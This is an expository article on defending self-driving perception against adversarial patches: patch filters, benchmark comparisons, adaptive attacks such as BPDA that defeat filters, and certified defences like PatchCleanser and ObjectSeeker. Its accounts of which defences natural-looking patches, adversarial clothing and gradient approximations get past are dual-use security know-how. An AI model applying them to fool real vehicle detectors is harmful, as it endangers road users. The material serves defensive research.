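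If a detector raised one false alarm an hour and a car met an attacked sign once in 10,000 hours of driving, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for each real one, even if the detector caught every attack. The car's response to an alarm therefore has to be mild enough to repeat often, such as easing off the accelerator and checking the map. Hard braking would give attackers another way to cause a crash, since they could trigger it by lowering the network's confidence.

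## Can an adversarial patch be found and removed?

A patch filter removes the suspicious area of an image so that the detector can work on the rest, whereas an alarm still leaves the car to decide what to do. Filters work well against the conspicuous, noisy patches they were designed for. In a 2025 benchmark, the best three raised average precision under attack from about 31 to about 76 per cent. Filters do much worse when the pattern looks natural, covers most of an object or appears small in a high-resolution driving image. Attackers who know how a filter works can also get past several of them.

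Most filters follow the same plan. An algorithm marks the suspicious pixels in a mask $\hat{M}$ and replaces them with a filling $r$, which may be plain black, a blurred copy or a repainted scene:

$$x' = (1-\hat{M}) \odot x + \hat{M} \odot r$$

The detector then processes $x'$. It needs no retraining, so a car maker could add a filter to an existing system.

Blanking out the patch works well against appearing attacks, because the false object disappears with the patch. In a hiding attack, the patch usually lies on the real object, so the filter also covers part of what the car needs to detect. A stop sign with a black rectangle on it is still easier to recognise than one with an optimised pattern, because the rectangle hides part of the sign but doesn't push the scores towards a wrong answer.

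### How filters locate a patch

The simplest filters rely on what patches tend to look like. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, start from the observation that optimised patches are full of abrupt changes in brightness. Their method, LGS, measures how much the brightness changes from each pixel to the next and rescales the result to a value $g$ between 0 and 1. It sets $g$ to zero in every window of 15 by 15 pixels where the average is 0.1 or less, and darkens the remaining pixels:

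$$x' = x \odot \big(1 - \min(1,\, \lambda g)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 2.3$, a pixel with $g = 0.2$ keeps 54 per cent of its brightness, and one with $g$ above 0.43 turns black. When noise covered about 4 per cent of each photograph, an ImageNet classifier's accuracy was 0.8 per cent without LGS and 69.4 per cent with it. On clean photographs, LGS lowered accuracy from 75.6 to 71.1 per cent, because real objects also have sharp edges. The loss could be larger for road signs than for most objects, because signs have borders and lettering.

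Jedi uses entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values in a window are:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of pixels with brightness $v$. An even grey area has entropy 0, and a window in which all 256 brightness levels are equally common has entropy 8. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Jedi marks the windows with high entropy, completes the mask with a small network and paints over the masked area to match its surroundings.

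Other filters learn what patches look like from examples. *Segment and Complete* (SAC; Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to label every pixel as patch or background, then attacks the network and trains it further on the patches that fool it. SAC also fills gaps in the resulting mask. If the patch is a square of $s$ by $s$ pixels, SAC checks every square of that size in the image and covers those that differ from the network's mask in at most $\gamma s^2$ pixels. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, the network could get 2,000 pixels wrong on a patch of 100 by 100, and the final mask would still cover the whole patch. This guarantee does not apply if the network misses the patch altogether.

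NAPGuard trains a detector to draw boxes around patches. Ad-YOLO adds "patch" to the classes that the ordinary detector already knows.

PAD needs no examples of patches. It looks for areas that have little in common with their surroundings and that react differently to image compression. It then uses the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose network that outlines objects of any kind, to find the patch's exact edge.

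Generative models offer another way to find patches. NutNet runs the image through a network trained to reproduce clean images and treats the areas that the network reproduces badly as patches. According to *DiffPAD* (2024), DIFFender uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to locate the patch and then rebuild the picture. *DisPatch* (2025) first regenerates the image content with a diffusion model and then corrects the result, so it does not have to cut the patch out.

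### Eleven defences under the same attacks

Designers usually test such methods on patches of their own choosing, which makes the results hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues ran 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. They made 94 kinds of patch and pasted each onto everyday photographs from two collections, which gave 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels. The main test measured how well the detectors find people when patches are meant to hide them. The attacker knew the detector but did not take the defence into account.

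The table gives the average precision, in per cent, for nine of the defences. The other two are certified defences, whose proofs assume limits on the number and size of patches, so Zheng and colleagues tested them separately. Zmask, the one method not described above, looks for unusually strong signals inside the detector.

| Defence | Average over detectors | Lowest score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
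| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 |

The best three differ by less than a point in average score but by almost 15 points in lowest score. The lowest score is the better guide here, because an attacker who can try several patches will use the one that works.

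Some methods are too slow for use in a car. At 40 km/h, a car travels about 330 metres while PAD processes one image and 38 metres while Jedi does. The stop sign in the earlier example became legible at 50 metres, and the car had to recognise it within the next 28.6 metres. A camera that takes 20 frames a second leaves 0.05 seconds to process each one. Only SAC is that fast, though Ad-YOLO and NutNet come close. Faster hardware would help, but PAD would have to run about 600 times as fast to keep up with the camera.

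A filter can also lower a detector's score. The patches did the least damage to YOLOv7, which still scored 65.1 per cent without a defence. Adding NutNet lowered that to 63.7 per cent, and adding DIFFender lowered it to 56.5 per cent.

### Finding the patch is only part of the job

Zheng and colleagues found that the match between a filter's mask and the real patch, which researchers often use to judge filters, is a poor guide to protection. NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other method, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average.

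Mask overlap is only loosely connected to average precision, as the results for AdvPatch, a colourful and noisy pattern, show. The masks of SAC, PAD and NutNet all overlapped the true patches by about 21 per cent, yet average precision was 52 per cent with SAC, 68 with PAD and 72 with NutNet. SAC tends to draw masks that are too small, which can leave enough of the pattern visible to fool the detector. PAD's masks also cover a lot of background, which lowers the overlap but does little harm as long as the person stays visible.

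Patch size has a similar effect. The filters located large patches more easily than small ones but protected people less well against the large ones. One likely reason is that blanking out a large patch hides more of the person.

### Patches that look natural

Some attacks use an image generator to make patches that look like a dog or a cartoon. The table shows average precision for two conspicuous attacks, AdvPatch and T-SEA, and two natural-looking ones, GNAP and DM-NAP.

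| Attack | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| GNAP (natural) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP (natural) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 84.6 | 81.3 |

SAC made no difference to the natural-looking patches, and the other defences helped only a little. The usual explanation was that natural patches contain less of the fine, high-frequency detail that filters react to, but Zheng and colleagues compared the frequencies in natural and conspicuous patches and found little difference. They then compared the features that a neural network extracts from each kind of patch, and found that the conspicuous kinds resembled one another more than they resembled the natural ones. This suggests that filters miss natural patches because the filters were trained on, or tuned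 to, conspicuous ones.

The table also shows that these natural patches were weak. Even without a defence, the detectors scored over 70 per cent, so a filter had little damage to undo. With PAD or NutNet, people were easier to detect under the natural attacks than under the conspicuous ones. The need to look natural restricts the pattern, which seems to weaken the attack considerably. Relying on that weakness would be risky, however, because the 2025 attack DiffSign also used an image generator, and its pictures passed for road signs in most frames.

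Training the filters on a wider variety of patches does help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their new collection, and average precision rose by a mean of 15.1 points over seven attacks. For the two attacks absent from the training set, the mean gain was about 29 points. SAC's rise from 4.2 to 71.3 per cent on one of them, AdvCloak, accounts for much of that gain. Ad-YOLO rose only from 18.3 to 22.4 per cent on the same attack, so more variety doesn't protect every filter against every new pattern.

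### Patterns absent from training

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested how well a detector trained on one adversarial patch recognises others. Their system decides whether an image contains a patch but does not remove it. They used ten patches and a simple classifier that took its features from a standard image network. When trained and tested on the same patch, the best combination was right about 99 per cent of the time. When trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best combination averaged 79.9 per cent accuracy on one image collection and 76.9 per cent on the other. Random noise in the images lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6 percentage points.

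Training on a single patch is a harsh test, and the results depended on which patch was used. The best one raised accuracy on the rest to about 85 per cent. But all ten came from one published collection, so a new attack could differ more. Even 80 per cent accuracy is far too low for a moving car. If the errors fell equally on clean and attacked images, a camera taking 20 frames a second would produce four false alarms a second.

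Clothing is an even harder test, because the pattern covers most of the object and has no clear outline. Zhang, Hu and colleagues optimised a pattern on three versions of one detector: an undefended one, an adversarially trained one and one that limits the strength of its internal signals. They then printed it on a shirt and trousers and filmed two people turning in a circle 4 metres from the camera. Without a defence, the detector missed the wearer in 96.1 per cent of frames. It missed them in 82.8 per cent with LGS and 87.5 per cent with Jedi, although the team had not adapted the pattern to either defence.

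SAC and NAPGuard left the success rate unchanged on each of four sets of clothes, probably because they never marked enough of the pattern to matter. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) reports a similar failure in the CARLA driving simulator, where segmentation networks completely removed noisy patches from vehicles but missed a camouflage-like mosaic, even after retraining on patches from the simulator.

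Better detection would not solve the problem of clothing. A filter that marked the whole pattern would blank out most of the person.

### Printed patches and driving images

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 kinds of patch and photographed them with a phone, in 540 frames. The attacks weakened with distance, with average precision rising from about 60 per cent at close range to 85 per cent at 9 metres. The filters did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch directly, where average precision was 30 to 50 per cent lower than at other angles. They did better in bright light than in dim light.

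LGS and NAPGuard removed the printed patches well. Methods that did well on digital images generally did well here too, except PAD, which often mistook people for patches and erased them. In traffic, that error would hide people from the detector, just as a hiding attack does.

The filters did worst on the frontal view, which is the view a car usually has of a road sign. The distances are also short for driving. A car with a reaction time of 1 second can stop within 9 metres only at 22 km/h or less. Farther away, the attack may be weaker, but the filter also has fewer pixels to find it with.

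In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested PAD and NAPGuard on driving photographs 1,200 to 1,900 pixels wide, in which pedestrians were often small. NAPGuard's average precision at locating patches fell from 99.5 per cent on the everyday photographs of people used in its training to between 43 and 58 per cent on the driving images.

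For PAD, the team counted an image as successfully attacked only if at least one pedestrian had no detection box touching them. PAD lowered the share of successfully attacked images from 23.3 to 18.0 per cent on the everyday photographs. It lowered the share slightly on two of the four driving collections, but on the other two the share rose, from 38.4 to 50.7 per cent and from 43.1 to 48.4 per cent. PAD often missed the patch or found only part of it, and sometimes blanked buildings behind the pedestrians instead.

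The strict count also corrects a weakness of average precision. If a patch causes the detector to draw three small boxes on a person instead of one large one, the person counts as missed under average precision and the boxes count as false detections. A car would still brake for any of them. Some of the damage in the benchmark, and some of the apparent gain from filters, may therefore have no effect on how a car would behave.

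### Attackers who know the filter

To adapt a patch to a filter, the attacker needs the gradient through both the filter and the detector, but many filters block it. For instance, a mask whose values are all either 0 or 1 usually stays the same when the image changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The usual way around this is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter $D$ to get the detector's answer, but replaces it with something simpler when calculating the gradient. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes the most common choice, which is to pretend that the filter leaves the image unchanged:

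$$\nabla_x L\big(f(D(x))\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u = D(x)}$$

Zheng and colleagues attacked the filters with knowledge of how each one works. They defeated SAC easily, and they defeated LGS by rewarding smooth patches, which have few of the abrupt changes that LGS suppresses. PAD was the most resistant of the methods that segment or detect patches, which the team attributes to the size and complexity of its Segment Anything Model. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, whose resistance they attribute to the randomness of its diffusion model, which changes the result from run to run.

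Jedi and Zmask also remained effective, but for a different reason, which is that evading them weakens the patch. A low-entropy patch escapes Jedi but has less room for an effective pattern, and a patch that causes no unusually strong signals escapes Zmask but influences the detector less.

Liu and colleagues reported in 2021 that SAC withstood strong adaptive attacks, and Naseer and colleagues called LGS by far the most resistant of the methods they compared. Newer attacks contradicted both claims. In *IAP* (2025), for example, nearly invisible patches fooled an image classifier protected by SAC every time, while the other patch attacks tested succeeded at most 11.6 per cent of the time. Such faint patterns might be lost in printing, but they show that SAC depends on patches being conspicuous.

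### Does a difficult search make a defence secure?

PAD and DIFFender resist adaptive attacks because the attacker's search is difficult. An effective patch may still exist even if a particular search failed to find one.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares what various filters do to clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression change them little, so BPDA's assumption that the filter leaves the image unchanged is nearly true, and the attack works. Diffusion models alter even clean images considerably, so the same assumption leads the attacker's search in the wrong direction.

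An attacker with enough computing power can calculate the exact gradient instead. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) did this for three defences that clean faint noise out of images before classification. Their accuracy under attack fell to 33.5, 24.1 and 0 per cent, well below the results of tests with BPDA. These were not patch defences, but DIFFender's resistance also depends on the gradient being hard to calculate.

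Randomness does not make a defence more reliable either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined a defence that randomly masks parts of the image. Its designers had tested it with an attack that they restarted many times, but they had not averaged over the random masks at each step. An attack that did so reduced the defence's accuracy below that of adversarial training alone. A patch attacker could average over a filter's random choices in the same way, though this would take more computation.

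PAD missed patches on driving images because they were small. These patches had not been adapted to evade PAD. A complicated filter can make it harder for an attacker to search for a patch that evades it, but still fail to detect a patch made without that search.

Jedi is sounder in principle because it restricts the patch itself, but how much this hinders an attacker depends on the size of the pattern. Clothing has room for a large pattern, and the adversarial clothes made by Zhang, Hu and colleagues defeated Jedi even though they were not designed to.

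Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. They added each filter to the same adversarially trained detector and adapted the attack to the combination. The table shows average precision for detecting people, in per cent.

| Filter added | Square patch | Patch on a T-shirt | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
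|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| SAC | 55.5 | 9.0 | 26.1 | 41.0 |
| Jedi | 72.0 | 30.2 | 28.6 | 40.7 |
| LGS | 63.3 | 35.4 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| NAPGuard | 82.1 | 36.8 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| ASD | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

SAC again added no protection. Jedi and NAPGuard helped against patches but not against textures. Among the older methods, LGS probably has the most trustworthy figures, because the team could calculate the gradient through it directly, whereas for Jedi they had to treat the filter as if it changed nothing. LGS did better here than in the benchmark's adaptive test, perhaps because the adversarially trained detector resists the smooth, faint patterns that would get past LGS.

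ASD, the team's own method, builds on that division of labour. It compares neighbouring pixels, then 2-by-2 blocks, then 4-by-4 blocks, and blurs areas with large differences. The detector runs on four versions of the image, and ASD merges the results. Adversarial training is meant to handle patterns too faint for the filter to mark. An attack limited to low contrast cut ASD's score on the square patch to 58.8 per cent with an ordinary detector, while the strongest of three adaptive attacks cut it only to 88.0 per cent with an adversarially trained one.

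The argument that these two parts leave no gap is incomplete. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that a faint change to the image produces only small differences between blocks, and conclude that a pattern with small differences must be faint. That conclusion does not follow, because a large, even area of strong colour has no differences inside it yet may be far from the original image. In one of their attacks, they penalised large differences directly and found no pattern with small differences that worked. This is encouraging, but they used only one setting for the penalty.

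Training can achieve much of this without a filter. ASD does about 10 points better than the detector that Li and colleagues trained on patches and faint noise when tested on the square patch and the repeating texture, but slightly worse on the camouflage. It also has to run detection four times for every frame.

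## Can it be proved that no sticker of a given size changes the answer?

This can be proved, but only for some images. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change its answer on a given image. In November 2026, researchers reported such proofs for 60 per cent of the German traffic signs they tested, against any single square sticker covering 2.4 per cent of the image. The defence also misread more unaltered signs than an ordinary classifier did. Guarantees for detectors are much weaker when the sticker is on the object itself.

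### How PatchCleanser works

The traffic-sign result builds on *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), a defence designed for any image classifier. PatchCleanser covers each place where a patch could be, one at a time, and compares the classifier's answers, whereas a patch filter tries to find the patch.

This requires a set of masks, here blank squares, such that at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. Suppose the patch is at most $p$ pixels wide and each mask starts $s$ pixels after the one before. The masks leave no gap if their width $m$ is at least

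$$m = p + s - 1$$

Suppose the first mask starts at pixel 0 and the second at pixel $s$. A patch $p$ pixels wide that starts to the left of the second mask starts at pixel $s-1$ at the latest, so it ends no later than pixel $s+p-2$. A first mask of width $p+s-1$ ends at that same pixel and therefore covers the patch. For an image 32 pixels wide and a patch 5 pixels wide, masks of 9 pixels can start at pixels 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23. With six positions in each direction, the set has 36 masks.

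PatchCleanser first runs the classifier on 36 copies of the image, each with a mask over a different part. If the image is unaltered, the copies usually all get the same label, and PatchCleanser outputs that label. If the image has been attacked, at least one mask hides the patch. The classifier usually labels that copy correctly and gives others the attacker's label, and this disagreement starts a second round.

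The patch may be visible in 35 of the 36 copies, so a majority vote could be wrong. PatchCleanser therefore checks each minority answer. It keeps the mask that produced the answer and adds every mask in the set to it, one at a time. If the classifier gives the same answer for all the resulting copies, PatchCleanser outputs that answer. Otherwise, it discards the answer and tries the next one. If no minority answer survives, it outputs the majority answer.

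Suppose a stop sign carries a sticker, and the classifier labels 33 masked copies "speed limit 80", two "stop" and one "keep right". The sticker is still visible in the "keep right" copy, so the label changes to "stop" when a second mask hides the sticker, and PatchCleanser discards "keep right". In the "stop" copies, the first mask already hides the sticker. Adding a second mask doesn't change the label, so PatchCleanser outputs "stop".

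### The proof

The guarantee holds for a clean image $x$ with true label $y$ if the classifier $f$ gives the right label under every pair of masks:

$$f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

Each mask $m_i$ is 0 inside its square and 1 elsewhere. The case $i = j$ is a single mask.

Now let an attacker paste any pattern into the patch area, which gives the image $x'$, and let $m^*$ be a mask that covers the patch. The two images differ only under that mask, so $x' \odot m^* = x \odot m^*$. Any copy of the attacked image that includes $m^*$ is therefore identical to a masked copy of the clean image and gets the label $y$. PatchCleanser can output a label in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

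1. All copies in the first round agree. The copy with $m^*$ has the label $y$, so they agree on $y$.
2. A minority answer survives the second round. If that answer were wrong, adding $m^*$ to its copy would have changed the label to $y$, and PatchCleanser would have discarded it.
3. No minority answer survives, and the majority label wins. If the majority were wrong, $y$ would be a minority answer, because the copy with $m^*$ has it. Every further mask on that copy leaves the label at $y$, so $y$ would have survived.

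This argument holds for any pattern on the patch, so an attacker gains nothing by knowing the network, the masks and the rule. It also does not depend on how hard anyone has searched for a better patch. If some pair of masks produces a wrong label, however, the argument does not show whether a patch could fool the defence.

Certified accuracy, the share of test images that pass this check, is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the limit. Xiang and colleagues used a vision transformer, a common type of image network, to certify 62.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. On CIFAR-10, they certified 89.1 per cent against a patch covering 2.4 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point in both cases.

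The defence is slow. With 36 masks it took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph, and a car at 40 km/h travels 7.5 metres in that time. Using fewer and larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2 to 44.3 per cent. *PatchCURE* (2023) describes a version that needs less computation because it can apply the masks to the network's intermediate results, so the network's early layers need to run only once per image.

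### Why traffic signs are harder

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images from GTSRB, the German sign benchmark. The patch was 5 by 5 pixels on images 32 pixels wide, as in the example above, or 20 by 20 pixels on images 128 pixels wide. If a sign 60 centimetres across fills the width of the image, either patch corresponds to a sticker about 9 centimetres wide. The 36 masks, used singly or in 630 pairs, give 666 combinations, and an image is certified only if the classifier gives the right label for all of them.

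With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified 1.7 per cent of the signs for a small network and 4.8 per cent for ResNet-50, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. The rates were low because masks over the centre of the sign caused many errors. In the small network, each of the four central masks caused errors on 50 to 59 per cent of images, compared with about 3 per cent for a single mask at the border. A central mask can hide the digits of a speed limit, which makes signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test was certified.

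The remedy, mask-aware training, teaches the network to recognise signs under the defence's own masks:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,j)}\, L\big(f_\theta(x \odot m_i \odot m_j),\, y\big)$$

The algorithm draws two masks for each training image. One always comes from the whole set. Half of the time, the other comes from the 16 masks nearest the centre, and otherwise it comes from the whole set. PatchCleanser does not change, so the proof still applies. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

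| Network and training | Clean signs, no defence | Clean signs, PatchCleanser | Certified | Patched signs, no defence | Patched signs, PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

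The rise from 4.8 to 60.0 per cent is large, but the starting point was unusually low. According to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), PatchCleanser's designers fine-tuned their networks with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training images. The normally trained networks here were not trained on such images. Comparing the results with those of networks trained with Cutout would show how much the defence's own masks and the focus on the centre add.

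The patched signs were a mild test. Saxena and colleagues placed each patch at random and optimised it for 100 steps against the undefended network, which still classified about three quarters of the patched signs correctly. An attacker who chose the position and took PatchCleanser into account could cause more errors. For the retrained ResNet-50, accuracy on these images under the best possible attack lies between the 60.0 per cent guaranteed by the proof and the 85.7 per cent measured.

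### What the certificate costs on clean signs

Saxena and colleagues report accuracy losses of 0.6 and 2.4 points on clean signs, but these figures compare PatchCleanser with and without the new training. An ordinary ResNet-50 with no defence classifies 99.2 per cent of clean signs correctly. With the defence, accuracy is 93.7 per cent, which is 5.5 points lower, and the error rate rises nearly eightfold, from 0.8 to 6.3 per cent.

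Most of these errors come from the masking, probably because of how the rule for disagreements works. If a mask hides the digits of a "30" sign, the network may read it as "80". Adding a second mask leaves the digits hidden, so the wrong minority answer can survive the second round and override the correct answer from the other 35 copies.

If one sign in 1,000 is under attack, then per 1,000 signs the defence adds about 55 errors on clean signs and prevents 0.09 errors from patches like those in the test. An error under attack would have to be about 600 times as harmful as an ordinary one for the defence to reduce expected harm. The factor would be about 90 if the attacker could fool the undefended network every time and the defended network on every sign without a certificate.

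Saxena and colleagues report certified accuracy after retraining as an average over all 43 classes, so the share of speed limit or stop signs that get a certificate is unknown. Training can't recover digits that a mask hides completely, so the network has to rely on whatever remains visible at the edges, and it may have learned incidental cues that don't hold for signs elsewhere. The proof would still be valid for each image that passes the check, but fewer images might pass on another country's roads.

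The team trained each network once and used only digital patches. They also started from images of signs that were already cropped, so the proof does not cover attacks that keep the detector from finding the sign.

### Stickers and light beyond the limit

A certificate covers only attacks within its limit, and an attacker can exceed that limit. In Xiang and colleagues' tests of PatchCleanser on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 46.1 per cent for a patch covering 8 per cent of the image and 20.5 per cent for one covering a quarter. A designer can plan for a larger patch than they expect, since the same masks cover all smaller squares, but doubling the assumed width from 32 to 64 pixels lowers certified accuracy by 16 percentage points.

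The shape matters as well as the area, because a mask made for a small square doesn't cover a long strip. Xiang and colleagues found six rectangles that together can cover any rectangle of up to 1 per cent of the image's area, and built masks for all six. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs was 49.8 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent when the attacker could use only a square.

Defending against several stickers is harder still. For two stickers, each round must use pairs of masks, and a certificate requires the right label under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 such combinations. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8 per cent of photographs against two squares, each covering 1 per cent of the image, compared with 63.2 per cent against one square covering 2 per cent. Eykholt and colleagues fooled a stop-sign classifier with stickers in separate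 pieces, so a certificate for one small square would not apply to their attack.

The proof's first step assumes that every pixel outside the mask stays the same, so the proof doesn't cover light projected over a whole sign. Even for an ordinary sticker, the masks need to allow for slightly more than the sticker's width. A sticker 5 pixels wide in the image affects 6 columns of pixels if it doesn't line up with the pixel grid, and a mask set designed for 5 may fail to cover it.

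### Signs that may already carry a sticker

The laboratory check starts from a clean image with a known label. A car on the road doesn't know the true label, and the sign may already have a sticker on it. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat certified accuracy as an estimate of how well the defence will do in general, not as a guarantee for any individual image outside the test set.

A car could instead check whether the network gives the same answer under every pair of masks as it does on the unmasked sign. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this check never certifies an image that had a certificate when clean and now carries a patch that fools the network. Masking the patch restores the right label, which differs from the network's answer on the unmasked sign, so the answers cannot all agree. PatchCleanser still outputs the right label for such a sign, but the car has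 no proof that the label is right.

The MRCert defence covers parts of the image with up to four masks at a time. If the labels under two masks disagree, it looks for a single mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added, and outputs that label. It adds a certificate if some mask gives a label that stays the same when any three more masks are added.

The certificate then guarantees the same output for every image that differs from the photographed one by a single patch. The same image without the sticker is one of those, so MRCert must give both the same label. If MRCert would misread the clean sign, the certified label is wrong.

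Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert on 500 ImageNet photographs with optimised patches. When a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5 per cent of the image, had fooled the network, MRCert gave the right label with a certificate in 35.1 per cent of cases. With a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, it did so in 24.8 per cent. PatchCURE, which is related to PatchCleanser but needs less computation, could not certify any of these images.

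However, MRCert certified fewer clean photographs than PatchCURE against the larger patch, 39.5 per cent compared with 53.4. It also took 34 hours to check the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. A car at 40 km/h travels 27 metres in 2.4 seconds, almost the whole distance it had for reading the stop sign correctly in the earlier example.

MRCert is guaranteed in advance to certify every patched version of an image only if the image gets the right label under every combination of four masks. For patches of 32 by 32 pixels, 15.6 per cent of the photographs met this condition. PatchCURE has to meet the same condition to withstand two patches, and it failed on every photograph when the patches measured 48 by 48 pixels, each covering less than 5 per cent of the image.

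### Detectors

A road scene contains many objects, so one label per image is not enough. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give an image several labels, but driving also requires the objects' locations. ObjectSeeker, one of the defences that Wu, Guo and colleagues compared with AdROD, applies masks to detectors, which locate objects as well as label them.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it covers everything on one side and then everything on the other, which gives 120 partly covered images. Any line that doesn't touch the patch produces one image without it, so the defender does not need to know the patch's size or shape. An ordinary detector then runs on all 120 images and on the original.

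The same object usually appears in many of these images. ObjectSeeker drops a box from a partly covered image as a duplicate if more than 60 per cent of it lies inside a box of the same class from the original image. It then merges the remaining boxes that overlap strongly and adds them to the boxes from the original image.

An attacker could try to exploit this by making the detector draw a false box that causes ObjectSeeker to drop a good one. The damage has a limit. Let $o$ be the true box of the object and $b$ a box that the detector finds once a mask hides the patch. Some box in the final output then covers more than this share of the object:

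$$\frac{0.6\,|b| - |b \setminus o|}{|o|}$$

Here $|b|$ is the area of $b$, and $|b \setminus o|$ is the area of the part of $b$ outside the object. If $b$ covers half of the object and nothing else, the final box covers more than 30 per cent of the object. ObjectSeeker certifies an object if such a box exists for every possible patch position.

In the main tests, any overlap between the reported box and the real object was enough. Meeting this threshold proves that the detector reports an object of the right class somewhere over the real one, but not that the box is the right size. A box around the whole image would count, although it would give little information about how far away the object is.

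Certified recall is the share of real objects with such a guarantee. Xiang and colleagues measured it for ObjectSeeker on KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car, with a square patch covering 1 per cent of the image. Certified recall was 82.3 per cent when the patch was far from the object, 48.9 per cent when it was close, and 10.3 per cent when it could lie on the object, as a sticker on a stop sign does. The detector's average precision on clean images fell slightly, from 93.2 to 92.9 per cent.

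The low figure is partly due to the test. A patch covering 1 per cent of the image can hide a distant pedestrian completely, leaving nothing for any defence to detect, whereas a real sticker looks smaller as the sign gets farther away. But ObjectSeeker also did little against patches on stop signs in the comparison with AdROD.

ObjectSeeker does not protect against appearing attacks. It keeps every box that the detector finds in the original image, so if a poster makes the ordinary detector report a false stop sign, ObjectSeeker reports it too.

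Running the detector 121 times per frame takes more computing power than most cars have. With only 10 lines in each direction and images 1,280 pixels wide, one frame took 771 milliseconds on one graphics card. Using eight cards and images half as wide cut this to 40 milliseconds, with almost no loss of certified recall for distant patches. That is fast enough for a camera that takes 20 frames a second, but the car would need eight workstation graphics cards. Xiang and colleagues suggest running ObjectSeeker on only some of the frames.

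### Small changes across the whole image

Masks protect against a strong change in a small area. Randomised smoothing is the usual certified defence against a faint change spread over the whole image. It runs the classifier on many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise, and outputs the most frequent label. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies it to cars.

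Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $P_a$ be the probability of the most frequent label and $P_b$ that of the runner-up. No change $\delta$ can alter the output if its overall size $\|\delta\|_2$ is below the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(P_a) - \Phi^{-1}(P_b)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi(z)$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$.

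The formula follows from how far an attacker can move the probabilities. Adding $\delta$ to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $\|\delta\|_2$. The old and new clouds overlap, so the probability of each label can change only by a limited amount. At worst, $P_a$ falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(P_a) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ and $P_b$ rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(P_b) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. These worst-case values become equal when $\|\delta\|_2$ reaches $R$.

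Smoothing therefore uses measurements of how the network responds to random noise to give a guarantee against deliberate attacks. The guarantee covers the majority label over many noisy copies, not the network's answer on a single image. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because the defence can only estimate $P_a$ and $P_b$ from a sample.

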